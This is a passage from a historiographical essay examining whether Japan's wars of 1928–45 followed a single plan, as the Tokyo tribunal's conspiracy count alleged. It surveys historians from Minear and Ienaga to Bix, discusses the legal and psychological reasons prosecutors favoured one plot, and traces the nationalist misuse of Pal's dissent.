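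This testimony is difficult to use because the defendants were on trial for conspiracy, and a man accused of joining a plot will naturally say that he opposed it. Maruyama, however, was interested in the kind of excuse they chose. They could instead have defended the wars as right, as Tōjō partly did. The conference notes, published later, also show that some defendants, such as Tōgō and Kaya, had been opposed as they claimed, though they did not resign over it.

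Maruyama's analysis is hard to reconcile with the conspiracy alleged in Count 1, whose members were said to have agreed on an aim and worked towards it for seventeen years. But he also judged the defendants harshly, because he thought Japan's leaders had made an aggressive war possible precisely because so few of them would take responsibility for a decision.

The American historian Richard Minear used such findings to criticize the court. *Victors' Justice* (Minear, 1971), the first full-length account of the trial in English, found fault with its law, its procedure and its history of the war. On Count 1, Minear compared the majority's account with the work of historians such as Butow and Crowley, who had found changing governments and competing institutions rather than the continuous group the judges described.

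Minear wrote his book at the height of the Vietnam War. In an introduction to Yoshida's *60 Years On Japanese Debate the Tokyo Tribunal's Legitimacy*, he recalled that Vietnam had "g[iven] the lie" to American claims of innocence at the trial. He called the trial a travesty of justice, but said he had not meant that Japan's war was right. His anger at American policy affected the book's tone and perhaps made him readier to think the worst of the court, but his case against Count 1 does not depend on it. Crowley and Ogata had reached their conclusions from Japanese records, for reasons unrelated to Vietnam.

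Minear's critique is strongest against the claim that one group held a single plan throughout. It is weaker against the court's findings on particular events, especially Mukden, where research since the trial has strengthened the evidence of a conspiracy.

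## Historians who see design in Japan's expansion

Many historians who agree that the Tokyo judges misread Japanese politics still think Japan's wars were connected. Each war is easier to excuse if it looks like a separate crisis, so in Japan this view was partly an answer to critics of the trial, who often also denied that the country had fought a war of aggression.

### One connected war

The philosopher Tsurumi Shunsuke first used the name "Fifteen Years' War" in January 1956, in a magazine article on the war responsibility of intellectuals. That July he explained that he was objecting to a view he thought most Japanese held, that the fighting in China was a string of incidents separate from the war with the United States, and that only the American war had been a mistake. This view let them regret Pearl Harbor without asking what Japan had been doing in China for the previous ten years.

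The historian Ienaga Saburō did the most to spread the idea. In *The Pacific War* (1968), he described the fighting from the explosion near Mukden to Japan's surrender as an indivisible sequence of wars. He kept the familiar title only because he thought too few readers would recognise the new name, which he used in a school textbook in 1974.

Kisaka Jun'ichirō, another historian who used the name, listed the three ideas it stood for: that Japan consistently intended to expand in Asia, that each war created problems that led to the next, and that Chinese resistance did more than anything else to keep the wars going. Only the first resembles the conspiracy in Count 1. One war can lead to another without anyone planning it, and Chinese resistance was not part of a Japanese plan.

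Eguchi Keiichi wrote a short history of the Fifteen Years' War. Yang (2023), in *Viewing the "Fifteen-Year War" Concept from Keiichi Eguchi's "A Brief History*, summarises his argument that Japan's rulers deliberately made these wars. Eguchi saw the Pacific War as an extension of the war in China, which was itself an extension of the seizure of Manchuria. He saw Japanese policy as torn between cooperating with Britain and the United States and pursuing an Asian "Monroe Doctrine", which would have kept other powers out of the region. He also found that many different bodies had shaped the decisions, so the fifteen years were not a war "systematically planned and implemented in advance".

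A historian who says two wars are connected has to show that the later one would probably not have happened without the earlier, while a prosecutor who alleges a single plan has to show that people intended the later war when they began the earlier one. A gang that robs a bank, steals a car to get away and takes a hostage when the police surround it is to blame for all three connected crimes, but nobody needed to plan the hostage-taking before the robbery. Tōjō argued in October 1941 that a withdrawal from China would endanger Manchuria, which is excellent evidence that Japan's wars were connected but almost no evidence that they followed a single plan.

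The thesis has weaknesses even as an account of a connected war. A truce at Tanggu in May 1933 ended most of the fighting in northern China until July 1937. The historian Usui Katsumi thought Japan and China had reached several turning points in those years, and that treating the whole period as one war hid the chances of avoiding a larger war. Hata Ikuhiko, a military historian, pointed out that the period lasted just under fourteen years, not fifteen. Defenders of the name replied that they were counting calendar years.

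Writers also disagree about when the series began. Some critics of Japanese imperialism started it with the war against China in 1894, or with an expedition to Taiwan in 1874. The novelist Hayashi Fusao, who wanted to vindicate Japan, counted a hundred years of war from the arrival of Commodore Perry's American warships in the 1850s and presented it as a struggle to free Asia from the West. Both critics and defenders of Japan could find continuity, so it is weak evidence of a plot.

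Futamura explains that the choice of name for the war had become political by the 1970s. People who stressed Japan's aggression called it the Fifteen Years' War, while people who denied the aggression used the wartime government's name, the Greater East Asia War. Critics of the name "Fifteen Years' War" complained that it simply repeated the Tokyo judgment. That criticism is reasonable when applied to anyone who treats the consistent intention as proved, but it does not apply to Eguchi.

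### The officers' study circles

The Tokyo majority traced its conspiracy to Ōkawa and gave a leading part to Hashimoto's Cherry Society. A circle of better-placed staff officers is a more convincing candidate. In October 1921 three military academy classmates, Nagata Tetsuzan, Obata Toshishirō and Okamura Yasuji, met at the German resort of Baden-Baden and began a movement to reform the army. According to Shindo's *Differing Visions of the Development of Japan as a National Defense State*, they formed a discussion group, the Futaba-kai (Two-Leaf Society), after returning to Japan, and somewhat younger officers formed another, the Mokuyō-kai (Thursday Society). The two groups merged in 1929 as the Isseki-kai (One Evening Society).

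Its members believed that Japan's next war would be a total war like the one Germany had just lost, and that the country had to reorganise its industry and society to win it. They agreed on three aims: to break the hold of officers from the old domain of Chōshū on the army's senior posts, to secure Japan's position in Manchuria and Mongolia, and to put three sympathetic generals in key positions. The generals included Araki, the future army minister, and Hayashi, who later sent troops across the Korean border without orders.

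The minutes of the Thursday Society contain some of the strongest evidence for an early agreement. In January 1928 Ishiwara spoke to the members about a future war between Japan and the United States. On 1 March Tōjō summed up a discussion by saying that Japan needed complete political control of Manchuria and Mongolia for its survival, and that it should prepare for war mainly with the Soviet Union. He said this two months into the period covered by Count 1 and three months before the murder of Zhang Zuolin. The Tokyo majority dated Tōjō's entry into the conspiracy to 1937, but on this evidence he had reached an understanding with other officers about Manchuria nine years earlier.

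The group also gained the means to act. By the summer of 1931 its members held nearly all the key staff posts in the Army Ministry and the General Staff, and Itagaki and Ishiwara were on the staff of the Kwantung Army. Kawada (2008), in *Nagata Tetsuzan and the Manchurian incident*, argues that Nagata used the group to influence army headquarters and so bring about the seizure of Manchuria. This conflicts with Kobayashi's account, in which Nagata doubted that Manchuria was worth the risk. Nagata may have wanted the territory but disliked the timing. Under either account, the plotters at Mukden had friends in Tokyo who shared their goal.

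Shindo thinks that Manchuria became a pressing concern for the group only after June 1928, when Kōmoto, one of its members, killed Zhang, though the March minutes suggest that some members had made up their minds sooner. The evidence is much weaker for anything beyond Manchuria. Ishiwara was predicting a war with the United States in the distant future, and Tōjō's summary named the Soviet Union, which Japan did not attack in 1941, as the main enemy.

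The group didn't stay united either. Its members had insisted on lawful reform through the army's own organisation, while officers prepared to use violence formed the Cherry Society alongside them. Araki was a disappointing minister who repeatedly gave way to the navy and the finance minister and filled posts with his own followers. Obata sided with him against Nagata. In August 1935 an officer from Araki's faction killed Nagata in his office, believing Nagata had engineered the dismissal of General Mazaki, the third of the generals the group had once promoted.

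### Preparing for total war

The desire for economic self-sufficiency outlasted these quarrels. It is the main theme of Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), which follows it from the First World War to Pearl Harbor. Barnhart begins in 1915, when Japanese officers in Europe reported that modern wars were long and that a country dependent on imports would lose. Ugaki, then a colonel in the Army Ministry, concluded that Japan needed its own weapons factories and secure supplies of iron ore and other materials. The ministry asked Koiso Kuniaki, a future prime minister and Tokyo defendant, to study the problem.

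Koiso toured Japan and parts of China and translated a German work on wartime self-sufficiency. He recommended that Japan draw up a plan to mobilise its economy and that it control richer territory abroad, such as China. He reached this conclusion about a decade before the alleged conspiracy began, and his reasoning applied equally to Manchurian coal, northern Chinese iron and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. A historian who sees design in Japan's expansion would do far better to trace it to Koiso's report than to Ōkawa's book about Japan's divine mission, because army planners acted on much of the report.

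Preparations began at home with a 1918 law that gave the government power over industry in a full-scale war. The first central planning board lasted only until 1922. Lecturers at the military academy later said it was abolished because it interfered in other ministries' business, but Barnhart found no evidence of the precise cause. Ugaki revived the work as army minister, and a new Resources Bureau opened in May 1927. From June 1929 every ministry had to calculate what it would need for two years of total war. That summer the bureau held a ten-day rehearsal in the Osaka and Kyoto area. It told the public that enemy aircraft had attacked northern Kyushu with poison gas, while officers took over civilian factories and measured how much they could produce, from aspirin to fuel oil.

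Other powers that had been through the First World War also planned to mobilise their economies, so industrial planning of this kind doesn't prove that a government means to attack anyone. Koiso's other recommendation is more incriminating, because it treated neighbouring countries as a source of supply. The navy had a similar interest in foreign supplies, because it had switched its main warships from coal to oil. By 1930 it was drawing more than 100,000 tons of oil a year from concessions in Soviet northern Sakhalin, but this was far less than it needed. It also worked with the South Manchurian Railway to extract oil from shale.

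But the wars repeatedly upset the programme. The bureau had meant to finish Japan's first comprehensive mobilisation plan by September 1932, but the fighting at Mukden disrupted its schedule. In July 1937, as parliament was about to consider an enormous expansion of heavy industry, the clash near Beijing grew into a war that the advocates of self-sufficiency had strongly opposed. The war consumed the materials they wanted to save and made Japan more dependent on American imports. Japan's leaders then turned to the European colonies in the south to escape that dependence.

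Barnhart calls the process a slow change from a need for security into an impulse for empire. In his account, Japan's leaders had a lasting purpose, which explains why conquests kept leading to further conquests. He does not show that they followed a schedule, or that they were united, since Ugaki, who had launched much of the programme, had fallen out with the army by 1937.

### The emperor as the missing centre

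Hirohito was regent for his father from 1921 and emperor from December 1926, so he was the only person at the top of the state throughout the period covered by Count 1. The Allies had decided not to try him. If he directed the wars, then the conspiracy the court found did exist, but the court misidentified its leader.

The American writer David Bergamini made that claim in *Japan's Imperial Conspiracy* (1971). Born in Tokyo and fluent in Japanese, he argued that the emperor and his relatives had led a long-prepared plan of conquest with the support of the whole elite. He said the plan's first drafts came from a secret institute that opened in 1921 under Hirohito's patronage, with Ōkawa as director. Webb, who had presided over the Tokyo court, wrote a foreword praising the book, and several American newspapers reviewed it warmly.

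Specialists on Japan, among them the British historian Richard Storry and the American military historian Alvin Coox, were scathing about Bergamini's work. He relied heavily on his own interpretation of diaries whose plain meaning often contradicted his theory. When a diarist recorded the emperor objecting to the army, Bergamini could treat the objection as staged for posterity, so almost no document could count against the theory. In 1976 the Cambridge historian Charles Sheldon went through the diaries for the 1930s and found that the emperor had repeatedly tried to restrain the military and usually failed.

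Bergamini also had to explain why members of the same conspiracy spent years obstructing and sometimes murdering each other. He presented the argument between army men who wanted to strike north against the Soviet Union and navy men who wanted to go south as a debate within the plot. But the records of 1941 show that the two services made commitments they did not want in order to outmanoeuvre each other and the foreign minister.

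Herbert Bix made a much stronger case, without relying on a secret institute, in *Hirohito and the Making of Modern Japan* (2000), which won a Pulitzer Prize. After Hirohito died in 1989, Japanese publishers released diaries by his chamberlains and aides and an account of the war that he had dictated to his staff in the spring of 1946. Bix combined these with the army's records and the work of Japanese historians such as Yamada Akira and Yoshida Yutaka. He concluded that Hirohito actively shaped policy by questioning ministers and commanders in private before they brought him a formal decision. Officers often revised their plans to satisfy him, so his silence at the formal conferences doesn't show that he had little influence.

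Bix emphasized the military actions that Hirohito tolerated. In September 1931 Hirohito accepted the illegal movement of troops from Korea with little more than a warning to be careful in future, and in January 1932 he issued a message praising the Kwantung Army. But he helped force Tanaka from office in 1929 and insisted on crushing the revolt of February 1936, and Bix argued that he could have stopped other actions too. Bix also argued that Hirohito moved towards war in the autumn of 1941 as his commanders answered his doubts about their preparations. Konoe told an aide that the emperor leaned further towards war each time they met, although Konoe had good reason to shift some of the blame for his own failure.

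In his 1946 account Hirohito said that he had approved the war as a constitutional monarch and that a veto would have led to a violent coup. Bix treated the account as a defence prepared while the Tokyo prosecutors were choosing defendants, which is a good reason not to take it at face value. But the fear of a coup was older than the account. In February 1933 Hirohito tried to withdraw his consent to the attack on Jehol, but his chief military aide warned him that doing so could cause a serious upheaval, and the attack went ahead.

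Other historians accept much of Bix's evidence but draw a weaker conclusion. Peter Wetzler, in *Hirohito and War* (1998), had already shown that the emperor took part in military decisions, but as one participant in a search for consensus, and that he cared most about preserving his dynasty. Noriko Kawamura, in *Emperor Hirohito and the Pacific War* (2015), portrayed him as reluctant to fight the United States and unable to impose his wishes on a divided government. The dispute is hard to settle because few records survive of what Hirohito said in private audiences. Bix often had to infer his approval from a question, a silence or the issuing of an order. Bix has strong evidence that Hirohito shared responsibility for the war, but less secure evidence that he could have prevented it. Bix did not claim that the emperor had planned the whole series of wars in advance.

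### Where the two camps part

Historians in both camps accept that Japan attacked its neighbours deliberately, that officers conspired to seize Manchuria, and that holding Manchuria helped cause the later wars. Of the writers discussed here, only Bergamini argues that there was a single detailed plan for the years from 1928 to 1945.

The two camps disagree about how much Japan's lasting aims explain its expansion. Those who see design can point to 12 December 1941, when the cabinet's information bureau announced that the new war had the same objective as the four-year war in China, and that its purpose was to build a new order in Greater East Asia. But Hara Shirō, an army staff officer at Imperial Headquarters, later recalled thinking that the bureau had gone out of its mind, because he took "Greater East Asia" to mean only the region where the fighting would be. Japan's leaders had gone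 to war without agreeing whether they were fighting in self-defence, for the new order, or for both.

Historians also disagree about whether the same people stayed in charge. Five of the men the Tokyo judges convicted of conspiracy had belonged to the Isseki-kai: Tōjō, Itagaki, Doihara, Mutō and Suzuki Teiichi. Tōjō, Mutō and Suzuki held important posts in Tokyo when Japan chose war in 1941. The Isseki-kai therefore comes closer to being a continuing group than any earlier candidate for the conspiracy. Yet Suzuki and Mutō had both hesitated over the choice of war, and Ishiwara, the most original planner among their old colleagues, had left active service. The members could have shared their training and outlook for thirteen years without keeping to one agreement.

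Historians disagree most sharply over whether the expansion was controlled from the centre. Kawada argues that Nagata's network at army headquarters controlled it in 1931, and Bix argues that the palace did, especially after 1937. Historians who stress improvisation answer that headquarters lost control of Ishiwara's generation of officers, and that Ishiwara then lost control of the next one. The first national decision to cover both the mainland and the south was the army and navy's compromise of August 1936, five years after the seizure of Manchuria.

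## Why the trials favoured a single plan

Many of the records that count against a single Japanese plot became available only after the trial, which helps to explain why the Tokyo judges missed some of the weaknesses in Count 1. The missing records do not explain where the conspiracy charge came from, because American officials had settled on it before they had most of the German files, and the Tokyo prosecutors copied it from Nuremberg. Lawyers had practical reasons to prefer one plan to several. The story of a small group of plotters also suited the authorities in occupied Japan and many ordinary Germans and Japanese.

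### Tying individuals to wars

A criminal court must connect something each defendant did to a crime, whereas a historian can explain an invasion by a shortage of oil or a quarrel between an army and a navy. The leaders on trial at Nuremberg and Tokyo had mostly signed papers, attended meetings and raised money, often years before an attack and far from the fighting. Bernays had proposed the conspiracy charge in 1944 partly to overcome the difficulty of connecting such acts to a crime.

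If the defendants belonged to one agreement, the Tokyo prosecutors could try them together and use evidence about any of the wars against all of them. Had the prosecutors charged each war separately, evidence about the explosion near Mukden in 1931 would have had no bearing on Shimada, who became navy minister in October 1941, and evidence about Pearl Harbor would have had none on Hashimoto, who had plotted the coups of 1931.

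Count 1 was especially useful because it linked defendants whom the prosecutors had chosen partly as representatives. Many of these men had never worked together, and the charge gave the prosecutors a reason to try them jointly.

American policy also encouraged a broad case. As Totani explains in *The Case against the Accused* (2010), the US government wanted a ruling that leaders who start aggressive wars are criminals, to deter others, so it told investigators to give priority to crimes against peace. The Tokyo charter allowed the court to try only people whose charges included crimes against peace. MacArthur had asked to try Tōjō and his cabinet before an American military commission, but Truman insisted on an international trial. A case against that cabinet alone would have needed to explain only a few months of 1941. But the prosecutors in Tokyo came from eleven countries, including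 China and the Soviet Union, which had fought Japan long before Pearl Harbor.

The legal explanation is the best documented, because American officials wrote down their reasons as they devised the charge. It explains why they alleged an agreement, but is less helpful in explaining why they alleged such a large one. As alternatives to the single plan, the Tokyo prosecutors also charged a plot to seize Manchuria and a separate, later plot to fight the Western powers. If they had relied on those, they would have lost the connection between the men involved in 1931 and those involved in 1941.

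### The lawyers' choice of documents

A. J. P. Taylor, who denied that Hitler had planned the war, thought the trial evidence had misled historians. In *The Origins of the Second World War* he complained that lawyers had collected the Nuremberg documents hastily, almost at random, for their briefs. "The lawyer aims to make a case; the historian wishes to understand a situation," he wrote. He also accused the four prosecuting powers of choosing documents that hid their own share of the blame. He thought they had decided before the trial that Germany alone was guilty, then looked for documents to support that.

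Taylor had some grounds for the accusation of concealment. When Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact in August 1939, they added a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. Alfred Seidl, who defended Hess, obtained a copy, but the judges would not admit it. They also left the protocol out of their judgment, although witnesses had described it in court. Any historian's account of the attack on Poland would have to include it, because the bargain helped Hitler to attack when he did.

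Selecting documents can distort the record even when every document is genuine and nobody is hiding anything. The meeting of November 1937 began as an argument about steel, but the prosecutors had every reason to read out what Hitler said about Austria and Czechoslovakia, and very little reason to read out files on steel allocations. If lawyers make the same choice thousands of times, a government that spent most of its time arguing over resources will appear to have spent it planning wars.

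John Wheeler-Bennett, a British historian of the German army, replied that historians should put the Nuremberg papers through the same "acid tests of scholarship" as any other evidence, rather than discard them. He had an interest in the matter, because he had helped British prosecutors prepare to cross-examine Papen, Neurath and Schacht in the spring of 1946 and had later based two books largely on the trial evidence. But later research has supported him. Historians have checked Hossbach's record against Beck's notes, and Tooze and others have used the economic files to supply much of what the prosecutors left out. Taylor had identified a real bias in the selection, but a careful historian can correct it with other sources.

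### A plot on one side and self-defence on the other

In an adversarial trial, each side presents its own version of events and attacks the other's. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), the American psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington observed that prosecutors usually offer one story that runs in order from beginning to end. This is partly because prosecutors choose which cases to bring, partly by considering whether the evidence makes a complete story that a jury can easily follow. Defence lawyers have more freedom. In the 1995 murder trial of the former American football player O. J. Simpson, his lawyers suggested both that the police had planted blood and that incompetent technicians had contaminated it.

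The Tokyo prosecutors alleged a conspiracy. The defence lawyers denied this and argued that Japan had fought in self-defence. Neither side had much to gain from arguing that Japan's leaders had deliberately attacked several countries for reasons that kept changing. The prosecutors would have lost the link between their defendants, and the defence would have conceded that the wars were aggressive. Judges who wanted to consider whether the aggression had been improvised had to construct much of the argument themselves.

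Prosecutors could easily change the story of the conspiracy to suit new defendants, as American lawyers showed at the later Nuremberg trials. Lustig (2011), in *The Nature of the Nazi State*, describes a memorandum of August 1946 in which a lawyer preparing the trials of German industrialists suggested reversing the story told at the main trial. In his version, the industrialists had dreamed of conquering the world's economy, realised that they needed military conquest first, and created Hitler as their puppet.

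His colleagues adopted the idea only in part. They accused the directors of Krupp, the arms manufacturer, of a plan that predated Hitler's government, but portrayed the chemical company I.G. Farben mainly as the regime's instrument. The judges acquitted both groups of crimes against peace. In Lustig's account, they did so partly because they thought of the Nazi state as all-powerful and treated businessmen as its subordinates, whereas the prosecutors had presented the businessmen as partners in power.

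### Experiments on stories and intentions

Psychological experiments offer some indirect evidence about why a single plan might persuade a court. Most participants were ordinary citizens or students acting as jurors, whereas the members of both tribunals were trained lawyers.

Hastie and Pennington argue that jurors turn the evidence into a story in which motives and goals link the events. Jurors trust the story more if it accounts for most of the evidence, contains no contradictions and fits what they know of the world. They also want it to be complete, so they find it less convincing if only coincidence connects important events. They are less confident in it if another story explains the evidence equally well.

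To test this, the two psychologists gave mock jurors the evidence from a murder case and varied only its order. In "story order" the evidence followed the sequence of events, while in "witness order" it followed the sequence of testimony in the original trial. According to *juries and stories* (2011), an article on OnFiction, a website about the psychology of fiction, 78% of participants voted to convict when the prosecution's evidence was in story order and the defence's in witness order. When the researchers swapped the two orders, only 31% did. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, attributes the difference to how easily jurors could build each side's story.

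A long conspiracy has many of the qualities that these jurors looked for, including a beginning, a motive and a plan that explains the later crises. A historian who says that officers seized Manchuria, that other men blundered into a war in China and that a third group gambled on war in 1941 has to introduce new people and motives at each stage. The experiment gives some reason to think that people would find this account less convincing, even if the evidence for it were just as good.

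But the Tokyo trial differed greatly from this experiment. The mock jurors dealt with a single killing, while the Tokyo judges heard evidence for twenty months and then spent more than six months preparing a written judgment. Hastie and Pennington also acknowledged, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, that they had not studied political cases, extremely violent crimes or cases that set a precedent, and the Tokyo trial fell into all three categories.

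Researchers who watched four judges respond to two cases thought that judges, like jurors, built stories. These judges paid more attention than jurors to the reliability of witnesses and the strength of each inference. They started with the legal elements of the likely verdicts and looked for evidence on those points. They also tended to decide by comparison, remarking for instance that a case was very like one they already knew. If the Tokyo judges reasoned this way, they would have looked for an agreement and compared what they found with Nuremberg. Four judges are too few to make this more than a suggestion.

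A second line of research concerns how people judge intentions. In *It's no accident*, Rosset proposed that people assume an act is deliberate unless something makes them reconsider. She asked participants whether short sentences such as "He set the house on fire" described something done on purpose or by accident. According to Shortcogs, a website about cognitive biases, the acts in the test are usually accidental, but participants who had to answer quickly judged more of them deliberate. Other researchers found a similar effect in people who had been drinking.

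Later studies have complicated this result. If seeing an act as accidental takes mental effort, people should also see more intention when they are trying to remember something else. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, tested this in one laboratory experiment and one online, and found no such effect. They did not repeat Rosset's test with time pressure, so their finding casts doubt on her explanation more than on her original result. Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, ran five studies and found the bias for simple, concrete behaviour but a different pattern for more abstract descriptions, so the bias may not apply in the same way to a charge as abstract as preparing a war of aggression.

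Even a strong version of Rosset's bias would explain little about the trials, because nobody in Tokyo disputed that Japan had bombed Pearl Harbor deliberately. The judges' doubtful step was to treat several deliberate attacks as parts of one plan, and neither her study nor the later ones tested that kind of inference. The experiment on the order of evidence is more relevant because it concerns how people connect events.

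### From Neumann's four powers to a gang of plotters

Some of the scholars who helped prepare the Nuremberg trial explained German aggression in a much more complicated way. They worked for the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency. The best known was Franz Neumann, a German lawyer and political theorist who had fled the Nazis. In *Behemoth* (1942) he argued that Nazi Germany had no unified state in the usual sense. The party, the army, the civil service and big business each held power and governed by bargaining with one another.

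Several historians in the same office had been influenced by Eckart Kehr, a young German scholar who died in 1933. Kehr had traced Germany's naval expansion before 1914 to an alliance at home between landowners and heavy industry. This kind of explanation suggests that many generals, officials and businessmen had helped bring about Germany's aggression, whether or not they had joined a plot with Hitler.

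The historian Kim Priemel has traced how the prosecutors handled these ideas. In the summer of 1945 the OSS scholars wrote long dossiers for Jackson's team on Nazi institutions and crimes. Neumann and two colleagues listed thirty possible defendants, including businessmen and second-rank officials. But Neumann grew frustrated as the lawyers reduced his analyses to the simplest stories, and he suspected they had hardly read them. Two months into the preparations, Jackson decided he had enough historical background and that the trial was now "a lawyer's job". In his opening speech he mentioned German reactionaries and militarists alongside the Nazis but gave most prominence to a criminal conspiracy.

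Scholars at the OSS share the blame for this simplification, because they helped to build the story of a plot before the lawyers dropped many of the qualifications. Lustig quotes an official who said that the OSS had the main responsibility for collecting proof of a "common master plan". The philosopher Herbert Marcuse supervised one of its dossiers, an overall account of Nazi plans to dominate Germany and Europe that suited the conspiracy charge. The historian Barry Katz even thought the structure of the prosecution's case had grown out of Neumann's picture of political, military and economic leaders running a closely integrated system. *Behemoth* can be read this way, because its four groups compete for power but must cooperate to fight a war.

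In Priemel's view, the story became popular in Germany because it cleared most Germans. If a small gang had planned everything, the rest of the population could see themselves as misled or forced to obey. Edgar Faure, one of the French prosecutors, recognised the danger at the time, noting that a German listener might take the defendants' conviction as his own acquittal. Jackson encouraged this conclusion when he assured the court that the prosecutors did not mean to incriminate the whole German people.

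In 1961 Taylor objected to historians who took comfort in putting the whole blame on a mad dictator and his henchmen. He thought many Germans had wanted to dominate Europe. But he mistook Jackson's case for the whole prosecution case at Nuremberg. The French prosecutors took advice from Edmond Vermeil, a scholar of German culture, and traced Nazi crimes back to nineteenth-century nationalism and Germany's uneven modernisation. The British and American lawyers who prosecuted the General Staff blamed a military tradition much older than the Nazi Party.

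The idea of a plot appealed to ordinary Germans, which helps explain why the story lasted after the judges had rejected much of it. That appeal cannot explain the charge itself, which American officials had devised before Germany surrendered.

### The emperor and the military clique

In Japan the occupation authorities had a strong interest in confining the blame to a small group. In January 1946 MacArthur warned Washington that putting Hirohito on trial would cause enormous unrest and might require a million troops for an indefinite period. He also claimed to have found no firm evidence connecting the emperor with Japan's political decisions, although his staff had made little effort to look for it. Australia wanted to charge Hirohito, but in April the Far Eastern Commission, the Allied body that set occupation policy, agreed to leave him out of the trial unless its members gave new instructions.

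Keenan, the chief prosecutor, then had to keep the testimony consistent with that decision. On 31 December 1947 Tōjō told the court that no Japanese subject would act against the emperor's wishes, which implied that Hirohito had wanted the war. Keenan used intermediaries to persuade Tōjō to correct this. A week later Tōjō testified that the emperor had consented reluctantly, on the advice of his government and the high command.

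The emperor's exemption does not explain Count 1. The American government had decided in 1945 to follow the Nuremberg model in Tokyo, before the Allies settled what to do about Hirohito, and the prosecutors could have named him as a conspirator under the same charge. But exempting him probably affected how they used it. They had to find the leaders of the plot among the officers and politicians below the emperor, and they had little incentive to ask what Hirohito had said to his commanders in private. The judges had to try his ministers without testimony from the one man who had received advice from all of them.

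Many Japanese were ready to accept this division of blame. In December 1945 George Atcheson, MacArthur's political adviser, noted that the public wanted to blame the major suspects for the war. According to Futamura, the prosecutors also portrayed the Japanese people as victims of their leaders. One company executive said during the trial that he had learned the war was aggressive and that "we had been completely deceived". Tsurumi Shunsuke later recalled that most Japanese were relieved that the emperor was not on trial.

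But some Japanese drew the opposite lesson from the same charge. On 13 November 1948, the day after the court finished reading its judgment, Nomura Masao, a journalist on the *Asahi* newspaper, wrote that Count 1 was a historical and moral judgment on the whole nation, though not necessarily a legal one. He thought the country could never have gone to war without organisations that ordinary people supported. Most people, though, seem to have found it easier to take the charge as excusing the public.

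Public opinion from these years is hard to measure because the occupation censored criticism of the military tribunals. In a government poll of August 1955, three years after the occupation ended, 19% of respondents thought it natural that the victors had punished Japan's leaders, 66% called it inevitable, and 63% said the victors had gone too far. The public had accepted the trial without much enthusiasm, so support for the trial's version of history may also have been weak.

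### What the prosecutors had time to learn

The lawyers deserve some defence, because they had only months to study events that historians then studied for decades. Jackson had less than seven months between his appointment and the opening of the Nuremberg trial. The Tokyo prosecutors began to gather in December 1945 and lodged their indictment at the end of April 1946, and many of the Japanese files had already been burned. Historians could later use logs, notes and diaries that the court never saw.

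Prosecutors also have to decide whom to charge and with what, usually before all the evidence is in and while the accused may be waiting in prison. Unlike historians, they cannot leave open the question of whether two plots were connected. They can reasonably put forward the broadest case that the evidence might support, because they expect the defence to attack it and the judges to reject what they cannot prove.

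The prosecutors had overreached, but within a year the Nuremberg judges corrected much of this by limiting Count One to concrete plans for war. Haste is a fair excuse for the prosecutors in the spring of 1946. It is a poor excuse for the Tokyo judges, because they had the Nuremberg judgment to guide them and much longer to think before they upheld the charge in November 1948.

### Why the Tokyo judges upheld the charge

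Totani notes that the Tokyo majority declared their "unqualified adherence" to the relevant opinions of the Nuremberg court because they feared that new reasoning in different words would invite conflicting interpretations. This explains why they kept conspiracy as a crime for aggressive war and rejected it for other crimes, but not why they found a single plot. If they had followed the Nuremberg test for a conspiracy just as closely, they would have found it difficult to date the plot from Ōkawa's campaigns of the 1920s.

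The voting rules made it easier for the Tokyo majority to ignore doubts. A conviction at Nuremberg required three votes out of four, so the two judges who distrusted the conspiracy charge could force the others to compromise. The Tokyo court decided everything by a simple majority of the judges present, so seven of the eleven could write the judgment they wanted without persuading Webb, Pal, Bernard or Röling. A conviction would have needed nine votes under Nuremberg's three-quarters rule, and the seven would have had to win over two of the others.

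The sceptics in Tokyo also disagreed with each other about the law and the facts, and Pal rejected so much of the case that he left the others little to bargain over. At Nuremberg Biddle was able to offer his colleagues a compromise, but by Bernard's account the full Tokyo court never discussed the draft findings, so nobody there had a proper occasion to propose one.

German papers let the Nuremberg judges follow the plan to invade Norway from the first suggestion to the final order. The Tokyo judges had fewer such records, which made separate plans harder to see. They did have the diaries and memoirs of men close to the throne, which described years of quarrels between cabinets, courtiers and the armed services. The judges read these quarrels as stages in the conspirators' rise to power, so missing records only partly explain why they saw a single plan.

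The choice of defendants may also have influenced the judges, although none of them gave this as a reason. The Nuremberg defendants had served one regime under one leader, so their trial would have made sense even if the judges had thrown out Count One entirely. The Tokyo defendants came from different governments and rival services, and without a single plot their cases had little to do with each other. If the Tokyo judges had rejected Count 1, they would have had to admit this after a trial of two and a half years.

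The Tokyo judges also depended on the conspiracy charge because they had set aside the counts on planning particular wars. If they had then rejected the conspiracy charge, they would have had to reopen those counts or convict no one of planning a war.

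## Whether guilt depends on a single plan

A person can knowingly help to start an aggressive war even if nobody planned it years before. The Tokyo judges could have rejected the claim of a single plot and still convicted 23 of the 25 defendants. Some writers in Japan have nevertheless treated the weakness of that claim as proof that the country's leaders were innocent, citing Radhabinod Pal's dissent.

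### Pal's admirers

In Japan the dissent became known as the "Pal Judgment" because the court's language department left out the word "dissentient". Nakajima traces the dissent's misuse largely to Tanaka Masaaki, a writer who had been secretary to General Matsui. Tanaka published *On Japan's Innocence* in April 1952, soon after the occupation's censorship ended. He quoted Pal fairly accurately, including the finding that Japanese troops had committed atrocities at Nanjing, but his title misrepresented an opinion about 25 men as a verdict on the whole country.

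Tanaka went further in a second book, a 1963 bestseller. He left out Pal's criticism of the murder of Zhang Zuolin, the seizure of Manchuria and the massacres. He also claimed that Pal wanted the court to consider only events after 7 December 1941, although Pal had written that the fighting in China from July 1937 was a war. Hayashi Fusao drew on this book the following year when he defended Japan's "hundred years' war" against the West.

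Pal later became a hero to Japanese nationalists. Admirers put up a monument to him at a Kyoto shrine in 1997 and another in 2005 at Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine to Japan's war dead. In a 1998 comic book, Kobayashi Yoshinori drew him declaring all the defendants not guilty, beside a caption claiming that Japan had fought to protect Asia.

Nakajima replies that Pal never cleared Japan. Pal called the evidence of atrocities "overwhelming" and the acts "devilish and fiendish". He accepted that commanders had a duty to restrain their troops, but he found too little evidence that these defendants had ordered the crimes or culpably failed to prevent them. He noted that other Allied courts had already punished many of the men directly responsible. On a visit to Japan in 1952, he spoke against its rearmament.

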